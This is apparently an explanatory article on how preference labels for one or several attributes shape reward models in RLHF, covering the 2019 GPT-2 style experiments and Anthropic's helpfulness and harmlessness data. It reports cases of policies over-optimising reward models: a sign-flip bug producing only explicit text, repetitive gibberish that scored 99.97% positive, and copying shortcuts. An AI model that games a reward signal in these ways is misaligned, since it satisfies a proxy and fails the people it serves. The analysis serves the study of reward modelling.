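# Preference Data for Single and Multiple Attributes in Reward Models for Language Model Tuning

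## What a preference label teaches a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes a language model towards text that people judge to be better. A pretrained model continues text in the style of its training data, and nobody has a formula for a good answer that could correct it. But people can usually say which of two answers they prefer. RLHF uses many of these judgements, called preference data, to train a reward model, which is a network that gives an answer a numerical score. It then tunes the language model to produce answers that score well.

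Developers can define "better" more or less narrowly when they collect preference labels. They can ask about one named attribute, meaning a property of a text that a reader can judge separately, such as sentiment, length, truthfulness or harmlessness. They can ask about several attributes and collect a separate label for each. Or they can ask which answer is better overall and let the labeller weigh the attributes. This choice affects what the reward model learns. It also affects which off-target effects appear in the tuned model, meaning changes in behaviour that the training data did not target.

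### From prompt to label

The procedure has been stable for years. The textbook *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides it into four stages: supervised fine-tuning, preference data generation, reward modelling and reinforcement learning. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on example answers. They then give it a prompt and sample two answers. A labeller, who may be a person or another language model, picks one. The two answers, with a label for the preferred one, make a preference pair.

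In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, the work behind the GPT-2 style experiments, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked labellers to compare texts rather than mark them out of ten. They had found early on that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful on synthetic tasks. They showed labellers four candidate texts at a time, because someone who has read the prompt can judge four texts nearly as easily as two.

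Almost everyone now trains on pairwise rankings and keeps ratings as secondary data, according to Lambert in *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course. Some information disappears even at this early stage. Anthropic's early work collected preferences on an eight-point scale, from strongly preferring one answer to strongly preferring the other, then reduced them to a binary signal for training, as Lambert writes in the course's companion textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A preference label also shows only that one answer was judged better than the other, and both may be wrong.

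### The Bradley-Terry loss

The reward model often starts as a copy of the starting language model with an extra layer on top that outputs a single number, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x. Training needs some assumption that links scores to labels, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the chance of preferring answer A to answer B depend only on the difference between their scores:

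P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

The function σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the label that came in:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, so the model assigns a probability of σ(1), about 0.73, to the labeller preferring A. If the labeller picked A, the loss is about 0.31, and training pushes A's score up and B's down with a gradient of magnitude 0.27, the probability the model gave to B. If the labeller picked B, the loss is about 1.31, and the push goes the other way with a magnitude of 0.73. The push on the scores is therefore larger when the model gave the labeller's choice a lower probability.

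This loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so a score has no meaning by itself. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same probability, 0.73. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that adding any amount to the scores does not change the fit to the data, as long as that amount depends only on the prompt.

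The size of the reward gap reflects how consistently labellers choose one answer over the other, regardless of how much they care about the difference. If 73 of 100 labellers prefer A, the loss is lowest at a gap of about 1. If 95 prefer A, the best gap is about 2.9, even if all 95 think the difference is trivial. So an attribute that anyone can see at a glance may produce a wider gap than an important one on which labellers split.

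The formula doesn't refer to any attribute, so the training code is the same whether the labeller answers "which text is more cheerful?" or "which answer is better?" The question affects the network only through the pattern of wins and losses, so the network can base its score on any feature that reliably separates winners from losers, even one the labeller didn't have in mind.

### Reward minus a penalty

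With the reward model fixed, developers tune the policy, which is the language model that will eventually answer users. The policy starts out identical to the starting model. Tuning then maximises the following quantity, averaged over prompts and over the policy's own answers:

r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives answer y, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability under the starting model. The average of the logarithm over answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution has moved from another. The second term is the KL penalty, and β sets its weight. If β is 0.1 and the policy is twenty times as likely as the starting model to give an answer, the penalty is about 0.3, so a score of 1.5 counts as 1.2.

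Rafailov and colleagues give the usual reasons for penalizing a policy that moves away from the starting model. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without the penalty the policy may produce text unlike that data or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Single-attribute data add another reason, because only the penalty protects the attributes that the labeller ignored. Ziegler and colleagues, for example, asked people to judge style alone and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

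In the exact solution to this objective, the policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by e^(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. If the starting model gives both answers in the earlier pair equally often, their reward gap of 1 means that with β at 1, the best policy gives A about 2.7 times as often as B. With β at 0.1, the ratio is about 22,000, so a 73 to 27 preference among labellers becomes a nearly absolute one in the policy. Real training runs need not reach this optimum, but it shows which way training pushes the policy. The solution also only reweights answers that the starting model could already give. If the cheerful ones happen to be short, the policy's answers will get shorter as they get more cheerful, although no labeller asked for brevity.

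Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which rearranges this solution to express the gap between two answers' scores as β times the gap between their values of log(π/π_ref). DPO puts that expression into the Bradley-Terry loss in place of the reward model's scores. Training then adjusts the policy directly on the preference pairs, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning.

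### Three ways of asking

Keeping the answers fixed makes it easiest to see how much a preference depends on what the judge is asked. In *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 21 language models judged 50,013 answer pairs both overall and attribute by attribute. One prompt in the collection is "Why does the second batch of pancakes brown much faster?" Answer A is a brief explanation that the pan is already hot. Answer B is longer and covers residual heat, leftover batter or oil, and the type of pan.

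Of the 21 judges who compared answers A and B, 18 found A more concise, and all 21 found B's explanation deeper. Separate labels for conciseness and explanatory depth record both results, but a single label for the better answer must go against one of them. RewardBench, the public benchmark that the pair comes from, marks B as better. A reward model trained on that label learns to rank B above A, while one trained on the conciseness label learns the reverse.

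In principle, a single-attribute question is the easiest for a labeller because it takes one reading and one narrow judgement, with no trade-offs. Some of these judgements are still hard. Cao and colleagues found that when two of the model judges chose different overall winners, they still agreed 91.5% of the time on which answer was more harmful, but only 64.2% of the time on which was more factually accurate. Factual accuracy is also harder to judge than length, because someone has to check it. The label records nothing outside its question. If the question is which answer is more concise, a short false answer beats a long correct one, and the label doesn't show that the winner is false.

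Separate labels for several attributes preserve more information than one overall label, but they require more judgments. The study covered 87 attributes, each in both presentation orders, which took 182.7 million model calls. One overall question on the same pairs, judges and orders would have taken about 2.1 million. Asking paid human raters 87 questions per pair would be impractical, and the study's seven human raters judged only two or three attributes per pair. Attribute labels alone also don't show how a judge weighs one attribute against another, such as how much depth makes up for how much length. When two judges agreed on every attribute on which both gave a steady verdict, with at least 20 such attributes, they still picked different overall winners 14.5% of the time.

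An overall label records the result of that weighing but not the reasons. The labeller makes only one judgement, but it is a harder one because they must decide what matters. B may have won for its depth, its length or its mention of oil, and the reward model has to infer which from other pairs. According to Lambert, such a score combines helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste with the annotator's psychology and the interface. The weighing also varies between datasets. Cao and colleagues found that the wordier answer tends to win in the public dataset Nectar but to lose in another, PPE Best-of-K.

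People, like the model judges, seem to agree more about individual attributes than about which response is better overall. On 21 pairs over which the models disagreed, the human raters agreed with each other 57.6% of the time overall and 92.8% of the time on attributes. The researchers hand-picked those pairs, so the size of that gap doesn't indicate how large it would be in ordinary data. Across the full collection, the model judges agreed 74.0% of the time overall and 88.2% on attributes. This is a decent argument for asking narrow questions when labels are noisy and expensive. Human labels are expensive; Lambert counts a contract of about $500,000 as a small one.

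### Attribute entanglement

A preference label for one attribute can also teach a reward model about others. This is because of attribute entanglement, the tendency of attributes to vary together, in the same or opposite directions, so that a signal about one carries information about another. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) split a reward model into many component scores, fitted weights over them for each attribute, and found a correlation of −0.46 between the weights for scientific rigour and those for chat.

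Attributes can be entangled in the labels, in the texts that the starting model produces, or in the network's representations. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined the ratings that 1,396 people gave to 29,347 answers. It found that length, formatting and refusal language, which the accompanying survey of priorities never mentioned, were associated with the ratings at least as strongly as text measures of the attributes the survey did mention. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give an example of entanglement in the texts, where work-related prompts tend to draw formal answers, so topic and tone occur together. Entanglement can arise in the representations when all the attribute heads (outputs that each score one named attribute) take the same internal vector as input, as in the design that *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*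 (2025) analyses, because training one head can change the input to the others.

The location matters because the remedies differ. Clearer instructions may help a labeller who lets a general good impression influence every judgement. They don't help when two attributes always rise together in the texts, because labels on those texts can't be used to tell the two apart. The developer then needs different texts, such as an informal answer to a work question. The shared vector remains even with good labels on varied texts. *BiasReducer* (2026), a method for correcting biases in reward models, assigns one coordinate of a learned representation to each attribute and still adds a penalty for "cross-attribute leakage", which suggests that separate coordinates alone are not enough to keep the attributes separate.

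Eight cases, dating from 2019 to late 2026, each put one question to the test:

1. Sentiment and descriptiveness in GPT-2: how far can a few thousand labels on one style attribute carry a policy, and what else in the text changes?
2. Helpfulness and harmlessness in separate datasets: what does a reward model learn when two aims conflict and each has its own data?
3. One overall label or two labels on the same pair: does splitting the judgement teach the model anything that the single label hides?
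4. Scores on several attributes for each answer: do separate attribute heads really measure separate things?
5. Two attributes that rise together in the data: when can a reward model tell which of them earned the preference?
6. Pairs built around one stated criterion: can a developer vary one attribute and hold the rest still?
7. Truthfulness and toxicity data: what happens to behaviour that the data never targeted?
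8. One trained trait and twenty-three measured ones: how widely does a single-attribute signal spread?

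## Sentiment and descriptiveness: the 2019 GPT-2 experiments

In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI tuned GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, to continue stories in a chosen style. They trained one version to write happy continuations and another to write vivid ones. GPT-2 is now outdated, but its tuning objective is still in use. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from the same objective, a reward minus a KL penalty, and lists Ziegler and colleagues among those who brought it from control theory to language models.

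The experiments make a good first case because the task was small. Each continuation was about a sentence long, and the question concerned one attribute. Other attributes still had an effect, even though there was little room for them to matter.

### Four continuations, one choice

Ziegler and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on BookCorpus, a dataset of book text, then prompted it with excerpts from the same dataset, each 32 to 64 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). For each excerpt, they sampled four continuations of 24 tokens. They kept only continuations with a full stop between the 16th and the 24th token and cut the text there, so labellers saw something close to a finished sentence.

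They did this to make labelling easier, but it also gave the four candidates nearly the same length. Labellers couldn't favour a continuation for being much longer than the others, which removed one of the most common sources of confusion in preference data.

The sentiment labellers had to pick the "most positive and happy" continuation, taking into account the moods of the characters and the narrator and the mood that the events implied. They were also told to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative and not to choose it, even if its attitude was positive. The descriptiveness labellers had to pick the "most vividly descriptive" continuation, based on how many physical details it had and how vivid they were, ignoring details about abstract facts. Both groups also learned from about 50 comparisons that the researchers had labelled, so the written instructions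 don't define the task completely.

With four candidates, the loss needs a small extension of the Bradley-Terry formula. The reward model's probability for the labeller's choice, continuation b, is

P(b) = e^(r(x, y_b)) / (e^(r(x, y_0)) + e^(r(x, y_1)) + e^(r(x, y_2)) + e^(r(x, y_3)))

and the loss is −log P(b). With two candidates this reduces to the Bradley-Terry loss. The paper prints the formula without its minus sign. This must be a slip, since minimising the printed version would teach the reward model to give the labellers' favourites low scores.

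If the reward model gives the chosen continuation a score of 1 and the other three a score of 0, it assigns the labeller's choice a probability of 0.475, for a loss of about 0.74. If all four scores were equal, the probability would be 0.25 and the loss about 1.39. Training raises the chosen continuation's score with a gradient of magnitude 0.525 and lowers each of the other scores with a gradient of magnitude 0.175. The label contains no information about the order of the other three.

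How consistent were the labels? The researchers took 100 sentiment queries that several labellers had answered, and two of the researchers answered each one as well. Two labellers picked the same continuation 38% of the time, and two researchers 62% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect agreement, that is 0.17 for the labellers and 0.49 for the researchers. (The paper's main text gives 38% as the agreement between researchers and labellers, but the detailed estimates in its appendix put that at 44%.)

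So even the people who wrote the question disagreed about the happiest continuation more than a third of the time. All four candidates came from the same model and many were similar, so some of the disagreement was probably due to near-ties.

### What 5,000 labels bought

The labels were noisy, but tuning didn't require many of them. For each comparison below, Ziegler and colleagues had three labellers judge both models' continuations of 1,024 excerpts. The figures show how often the majority preferred the policy tuned on 5,000 labels.

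| The 5,000-label policy against | Sentiment | Descriptiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned GPT-2 | 88% | 86% |
| A policy tuned on 20,000 labels | 48% | 47% |
| A policy tuned on 5,000 labels collected as tuning went on | 50% | 48% |
| A policy tuned on a review-sentiment classifier | 77% | not tested |

Using 20,000 labels instead of 5,000 made hardly any difference, but performance fell with fewer than 5,000. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that one reason style needs so little data is that, as earlier work had shown, a language model can learn to classify sentiment from very few labelled examples. If GPT-2 already represents the difference between happy and unhappy text, the labels only have to show the reward model that this is the difference to score.

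Some evidence suggests that a more exacting target needs more data. In a separate test with a smaller, 124-million-parameter model, the team replaced the human labellers with a classifier trained on Amazon reviews, which always chose the continuation it scored as more positive. A reward model needed 20,000 to 60,000 of these comparisons before tuning against it worked nearly as well as tuning directly on the classifier's score. The two tests use different measures of success, so 5,000 labels may have been enough to satisfy people but not to reproduce a precise scoring rule.

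Labels on which people agree only 38% of the time can produce an 88% win rate partly because random disagreements cancel out over thousands of labels, while a consistent tendency remains. The tuning procedure also matters. For the style tasks, the researchers adjusted β, the weight of the KL penalty, during training so that the policy ended up at a chosen KL divergence from the starting model, 10 nats for sentiment and 6 for descriptiveness. (A nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms.) At 10 nats, a typical continuation from the tuned policy is about 22,000 times as likely under that policy as under the starting model. At 6 nats, it is about 400 times as likely.

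This procedure discards the strength of the labellers' preference. Noisy labels lead to small score gaps, which would change the policy only slightly if β were fixed. With a KL target, β falls until the policy has moved the full 10 nats, however weakly the labellers agreed, so the labels affect only the direction of the change.

The win rates need careful interpretation because the labelling company Scale AI supplied both the training labels and the evaluations. Ziegler and colleagues call this "perilous". A high win rate shows that the policy fits these labellers' judgements, including their quirks, but it is little evidence about attributes they weren't judging. The same problem affects the 77% result, since only one of the two policies had learned from the people who compared them.

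Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) gives some independent support. It rebuilt the style experiments from the released code and obtained nearly identical learning curves, despite using substitute datasets because some of the originals were corrupted or lost. The curves confirm that the optimisation works as described, but they don't replicate the human win rates.

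### The second attribute in the instructions

The rule about explicit text was sensible, but it added a second attribute to the sentiment labels. For example, labelers had to choose a glum conversation about the weather over a cheerful erotic scene. The reward model received only their choices, without any record of which rule each one was based on.

A coding mistake revealed how much it had learned from the second rule. During some changes to the code, the team accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues would normally have expected incoherent text from this, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, and the model still stayed close to natural language. Presumably the two reversals cancelled out for the penalty, so that training in effect maximised

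−r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

This objective is workable, and its optimum is fluent text with very low scores. If the reward model had learned only sentiment, the policy should have written fluent, very negative text. Instead it quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the prompt was innocuous. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after the run had finished.

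The four-way loss helps explain why explicit text scored lowest. A gloomy continuation can still win if the other three are gloomier, so its score settles at a moderately low value. An explicit continuation should never win if labellers follow the rule. The loss has no minimum for a kind of text that never wins, because lowering its score further always improves the fit a little. An absolute ban can therefore lower a score more than a strong dislike can, even though labellers never marked a continuation as "worst".

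The incident is an anecdote, with no published samples or counts, but it is hard to explain unless the reward model had learned to recognise explicit text and rank it below ordinary sad text. The reversed sign exposed this preference. In a normal run it would have been hard to notice, because it would only have steered the policy away from text that most readers wouldn't expect to see anyway. Anyone who had reused this reward model to measure sentiment alone would have got badly wrong scores on explicit text, and could not have predicted this from the 88% win rate.

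### What the KL penalty had to supply

The sentiment instructions did not cover whether a continuation should make sense or follow from the opening. For both, Ziegler and colleagues relied on the KL penalty, which they call part of the definition of the task. They wanted continuations to meet at least three criteria (sentiment, coherence and relevance to the opening) but collected labels only for sentiment.

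In the released code, the penalty applies to each token, while the style score is added once, at the end. In Hugging Face's example of a three-token continuation, the tokens' log probabilities after one update have changed by −0.33, −0.04 and +0.64 relative to the starting model. The sum is 0.26, so with β at 0.15 the penalty is about 0.04. Training can make a few tokens much more likely if the style score rises by more than the penalty, but otherwise the penalty pushes the policy toward writing as GPT-2 would have.

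To see what happens without the penalty, the team tuned a policy against the Amazon review classifier alone. The policy gave the same continuation to openings about a woman in love, a quarrel over somebody's clothes, and an aircraft that exploded: "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier rated this kind of output 99.97% positive on average.

The team also tried an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading probability over many different texts. The continuations became more varied but remained gibberish ("Love this ride instantly tightly"), with about the same average score. Staying close to GPT-2's own distribution had kept the text readable, and rewarding variety did not have that effect.

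The classifier was partly to blame, because it had never seen such text and scored it absurdly. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) argues that maximising reward alone is also a problem. Even a reward that captured human preferences perfectly would have some highest-scoring text, and a policy that maximised only that reward would put all its probability on that text. With the KL penalty, tuning becomes a kind of Bayesian updating in which the starting model is the prior, the reward is the evidence, and the tuned policy approximates the posterior. On this account, the labels contribute only the happiness of a happy story, whose coherence comes from the prior.

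An anecdote in Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022) suggests that this protection has limits. Researchers at OpenAI once accidentally over-optimised a GPT policy against a positive-sentiment reward model, and its stories then ended at a wedding party whatever opening they gave it. The text was usually still coherent and most of the transitions were reasonable, but the policy no longer stayed on topic. The account is second-hand and has no published data, so it can't establish how often this happens. But it shows why fluency is a poor test of whether untargeted attributes have survived, because a reader who saw only one of these stories might have found nothing wrong with it.

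### Why a perfect reward still moves other attributes

Each failure so far has had an obvious cause, such as a mixed instruction, a missing penalty or too much optimisation. Suppose a developer fixes all of these, so that the reward model measures the target attribute exactly, the KL penalty is in place, and training reaches the best possible policy. Other attributes will still change if they are correlated with the target in the starting model's texts, because the best policy only reweights those texts by e^(r/β).

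An idealised example, not a result from the GPT-2 experiments, shows how far unlabelled attributes can move. Let T be the target attribute, such as happiness, and U an attribute that nobody labelled. Both are measured in standard deviations from their averages in the starting model's texts, so each has mean 0 and variance 1. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their reward in the same way. Assume T and U follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.3, and let the reward be exactly T.

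The calculation takes three steps:

1. The starting density of T is proportional to e^(−t²/2). Multiplying it by e^(t/β) and completing the square gives e^(−(t − 1/β)²/2), up to a constant. The tuned policy's T is therefore still normal with variance 1, but its mean has moved from 0 to d = 1/β.
2. The KL divergence between two normal distributions with variance 1 whose means differ by d is d²/2. So a policy that moves by a given KL shifts the target by d = √(2 · KL).
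3. The reweighting depends only on T, so it doesn't change the mix of texts at any given level of T. The average of U at that level is still 0.3 · T. When the mean of T rises by d, the mean of U rises by 0.3 · d.

Putting in the two KL targets from the GPT-2 experiments gives these shifts, in standard deviations:

| KL from the starting model | Shift in the target | Shift in the other attribute |
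|---|---|---|
| 6 nats (as for descriptiveness) | 3.46 | 1.04 |
| 10 nats (as for sentiment) | 4.47 | 1.34 |

A correlation of 0.3 is modest enough that many people would have trouble seeing it in a scatter plot. Yet here it raises the average tuned text by 1.34 standard deviations, above about 91% of the starting model's texts, on an attribute that appeared in neither the instructions nor the reward. A correlation of −0.3 would lower the attribute by the same amount, and only a correlation of zero would leave its average unchanged.

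The KL penalty doesn't prevent this, because it measures total distance and has no term for any particular attribute. In the same idealised setting, a policy could raise the target by 4.47 standard deviations and leave U's average unchanged with only slightly more KL, about 11 nats instead of 10. Or it could stay at 10 nats and raise the target by 4.27 standard deviations. But the reward would have to be proportional to T − 0.3 · U, so somebody would first have to suspect that U mattered and then measure it. This is a good reason to label more than one attribute, even when a developer only wants to change one.

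Real texts won't follow the formula exactly. A shift of 4.47 standard deviations puts the average tuned text at a level only about four in a million of the starting model's texts would reach, and a correlation among ordinary continuations may weaken or even reverse at that level. Real policies also fall short of the optimum. Ziegler and colleagues could estimate the best attainable reward in their classifier experiments, and found that the policy was still significantly below it after two million training continuations, although further training largely closed the gap.

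One feature of the toy model, the target's rise with the square root of the KL divergence, has a counterpart in real training. Korbak and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Bai and colleagues in which expected reward was roughly linear in that square root throughout RLHF training, a regularity that the Bayesian account had yet to explain. This makes the example somewhat plausible as a description of the target, but it is not evidence about the size of the shift in U, which depends entirely on the correlation in the texts at hand.

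### What else changed in the stories

Ziegler and colleagues didn't systematically measure off-target behaviour in the style experiments. They reported how often people preferred each policy and printed samples, but gave no separate figures for coherence, topicality, offensive content or anything else that might have shifted. It would have been useful to score other traits as well, as later work did when it trained one trait and scored twenty-three others.

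The paper prints few samples, but the researchers drew them at random, so they are worth counting. For sentiment, there are three openings, each with three continuations from each model. Seven of the nine continuations from the policy tuned on human labels mention a smile, compared with none of the nine from untuned GPT-2. In one, "Gunnar smiled at Ailia and waited for her to smile back." Dialogue seems rarer after tuning. For the two openings that set up a scene between characters, untuned GPT-2 wrote speech in all six continuations, while the tuned policy did so in two of six.

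Nobody asked for less dialogue. The smiles are harder to classify, because a smile is fair evidence of a happy mood and the instructions told labellers to consider the characters' moods. But a scene can be happy in many ways, and the policy seems to have used this one repeatedly. We can't tell from a sentiment label whether the labeller wanted the smile itself or whether it was just the easiest sign of the happy mood they wanted.

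Only two of the nine continuations from the policy tuned on the review classifier contain a smile. Others read rather like product reviews. In one, a character announces "I love this whole room" in what had been a tense scene. Both policies were trained for positive sentiment, and each picked up the style of its own source of labels. The labellers' 77% preference for the human-trained policy may reflect this difference in style as much as any difference in cheerfulness.

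Something similar happened with descriptiveness. The instructions asked for details of what a scene "looks, sounds, or smells like", which could mean weather, rooms or landscapes. All nine of the tuned policy's printed continuations mention part of somebody's body, such as wide eyes, a wrinkled nose or fingers digging into flesh. Only one of the nine from untuned GPT-2 does. Coherence may have suffered too. In one story, a character already on a journey checks that nobody is following her, and the tuned policy's continuation has her stride out of a door.

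Nine samples per model prove very little, and the untuned model had lapses too, but the samples do show which measurements were missing. A short script could have counted smiles or lines of dialogue in the existing continuations of the 1,024 test excerpts.

### Summaries, where labellers had to weigh

The same researchers also used the method on summaries, where labellers had to combine several qualities into one choice. The source texts were news articles from the CNN/Daily Mail dataset and Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. The instructions described a good summary as useful, accurate about the important points and understandable on its own, and a bad one as including information that wasn't in the source. As before, labellers chose one of four candidates. This time the team collected 60,000 labels throughout tuning, with the policy's latest output among the candidates.

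The policy learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which made up 71% of the sentences in its Reddit summaries and 98% in its news summaries. For untuned GPT-2, the rates were about 4% and 8%, according to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019), the blog post that accompanied the paper. The human-written summaries in the two datasets contained even less copying.

The instructions did not tell labellers to reward or punish copying. Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations, and both probably hold. The first is that copying is an easy way to be accurate. The researchers checked summaries of 30 texts from each dataset and found 26 of the policy's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries accurate, compared with 6 of untuned GPT-2's summaries on each dataset. If labellers punish false statements and the starting model's summaries are usually accurate only when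 it copies, rewarding accuracy in effect rewards copying. This is attribute entanglement in the texts, with a much stronger correlation than the 0.3 in the example above.

The second explanation concerns the labellers, who preferred a verbatim copy of the source's first three sentences to the human-written summary for 97% of the Reddit posts and 89% of the articles. Accuracy is unlikely to explain this preference, since OpenAI reports that its researchers judged the human-written summaries to be accurate and better at capturing the overall message. The post suggests that labellers wanted to work fast and did so by following the rule "if the summary copies, then select it".

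The agreement rates fit this suspicion. They give the chance that two people picked the same candidate out of four:

| Who agreed | Sentiment | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two labellers | 38% | 46% |
| A researcher and a labeller | 44% | 38% |
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |

Labellers agreed with each other more on summaries than on sentiment, although summaries should be harder to judge, but they agreed with the researchers less on summaries. A shared shortcut would produce this pattern. The margins of error are up to five points, so the figures don't settle whether labellers used one. They do show why agreement between labellers is a weak check on quality, since labellers who all use the same wrong rule will also agree.

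These two experiments are not enough to conclude that one attribute is safe and several are dangerous, because they also differed in text length, label collection method and penalty weight. Quality control was harder when labels had to be collected during training, and Ziegler and colleagues thought that poor data quality was the main limit on their results. The starting model also mattered. When they started from a model already fine-tuned on human-written summaries, the policy copied only 6% of its Reddit sentences and 30% of its news sentences, but only 11 of 30 Reddit summaries and 20 of 30 news summaries were accurate.

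The copying may not be a stable result. Hugging Face reports that a run of the original code on the summarization task was slow and brittle. The reward went up, but the outputs didn't show the copying, and the policy seemed to overfit in some other way. Hugging Face didn't attempt a full reproduction, so this is a reason for caution about the exact percentages but not a refutation.

Ziegler and colleagues noted that choosing between four summaries with different faults can be hard, even for a labeller who has a clear view of whether each one is accurate, grammatical, free of repetition and complete. More labels would average out some of the noise, but the labeller would still have to decide which fault is worst. The researchers therefore proposed asking labellers to describe what is wrong with a summary, or to correct it. Two people who disagree about which problem is most important can often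 still agree that both problems are real.

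## Helpfulness and harmlessness collected as separate datasets

People who labelled GPT-2's summaries had to weigh several qualities in a single choice. Anthropic spared its labellers one such trade-off by asking about helpfulness and harmlessness separately. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers held one kind of conversation to collect helpfulness labels and another to collect harmlessness labels. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) reports that the resulting dataset, HH-RLHF, had over 28,000 downloads a month as of October 2026 and that more than 501 public reward models were trained on it.

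Separate collection makes the labeller's job easier, but the reward model then has to learn the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness from two sets of labels that often conflict.

### Two kinds of conversation

In both versions, a worker typed a message, a language model (usually with 52 billion parameters) gave two answers, and the worker chose which answer to continue the conversation with. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons.

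For the helpfulness data, workers asked for help with any text-based task and picked the more helpful and honest answer. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, such as toxic language or help planning a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful answer. The researchers trained the reward model to score the less harmful answer higher in these harmlessness comparisons.

Bai and colleagues mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They told workers that lying isn't helpful, but workers rarely checked facts and often preferred answers with broken web links. Researchers and workers agreed on only about 63% of a sample of about 320 comparisons. So these are single-attribute data in a loose sense. "Helpful" covers accuracy, depth, clarity and much else, and on an ordinary request, choosing the more helpful answer is close to choosing the better answer overall.

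The answers also came from different models:

| Source of the answers | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| The initial 52B model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The same model, showing the best of several samples according to an early reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Models already tuned with RLHF, updated about weekly | 22,000 | none |

The two datasets therefore differ in their prompts, the quality of their answers, and the question workers answered. No pair has both labels, though later datasets have pairs with both. A reward model trained on one set learns about one attribute on one kind of prompt, and most of the problems that follow come from having only one kind of prompt.

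### Training on one set, testing on the other

To measure the conflict, Bai and colleagues trained reward models on 42,000 comparisons each and varied the share of helpfulness data from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. They repeated this for seven model sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and tested every model on held-out comparisons from both datasets.

Models trained on only helpfulness data or only harmlessness data did "significantly worse than chance" on the other kind, getting fewer than half the pairs right. Models trained on a mixture could do well on both.

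The proportions of helpfulness and harmlessness data mattered much more for small models than for large ones. For large models, average accuracy on the two sets rose steeply as soon as the training data contained some of each kind, then stayed fairly flat. For small models, it changed more gradually and had a distinct peak. A second experiment used all the data but multiplied the loss on the harmlessness pairs by a weight. Raising that weight from 1 to 10 reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for the smallest model but only 1.5% for the largest.

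Bai and colleagues suggest that a mixed reward model first identifies which kind of conversation it is scoring, then applies the matching rule. Larger models may be better at telling reasonable requests from harmful ones. This is plausible given another of their experiments, in which they built a detector that measured how unusual a prompt's internal representation was compared with those of the helpfulness prompts, without using any harmful examples. For the best layer of the 52B model, a random harmlessness prompt looked more unusual than a random helpfulness prompt about 85% of the time. With ten harmful examples, the best figure rose to about 94%. Detection also improved with model size.

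If this account is right, a reward model trained on both datasets can learn to score responses to some prompts for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, without learning how to trade one off against the other. This works well on clear cases but may fail on a harmless question that looks dangerous.

### What an accuracy below 50% means

A reward model that had learned nothing relevant to harmlessness would get about 50% of the harmlessness pairs right. If a model gets 20% right, reversing its choices would get 80% right, so its scores contain a lot of information about which answer is less harmful, but it usually gives that answer the lower score.

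The helpfulness model learned to score answers that do what the user asked above answers that don't. When a user asks for help with a robbery, the answer it learned to score higher is the harmful one.

The harmlessness model fails for a slightly different reason. In its training data, the preferred answer was usually the one that gave the user less of what they wanted. Nearly all the requests in that data were harmful, so the model had little chance to learn that this pattern applies only to harmful requests. A model that had learned harmlessness should score a polite refusal of an ordinary question about the same as a good answer, because the refusal is no less harmful.

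An idealised calculation connects this to the correlations in the GPT-2 example. Take pairs of answers to harmful requests. Let H be the gap in helpfulness between the two answers and S the gap in harmlessness, and suppose that H and S follow a joint normal distribution with mean zero and correlation ρ. A reward model that measures helpfulness perfectly picks the less harmful answer whenever H and S have the same sign, which happens with probability

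1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

| Correlation ρ | Accuracy on harmlessness |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| −0.3 | 40% |
| −0.5 | 33% |
| −0.8 | 20% |

One published figure falls within this range. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) tested SteamSHP-XL, a public reward model trained to predict which answer people will find more helpful, on Anthropic's harmlessness data in *Llama 2*. Its accuracy was 34.2%, which corresponds to a correlation of about −0.48. Noise in the labels pulls accuracy towards 50%, so the underlying conflict is probably stronger.

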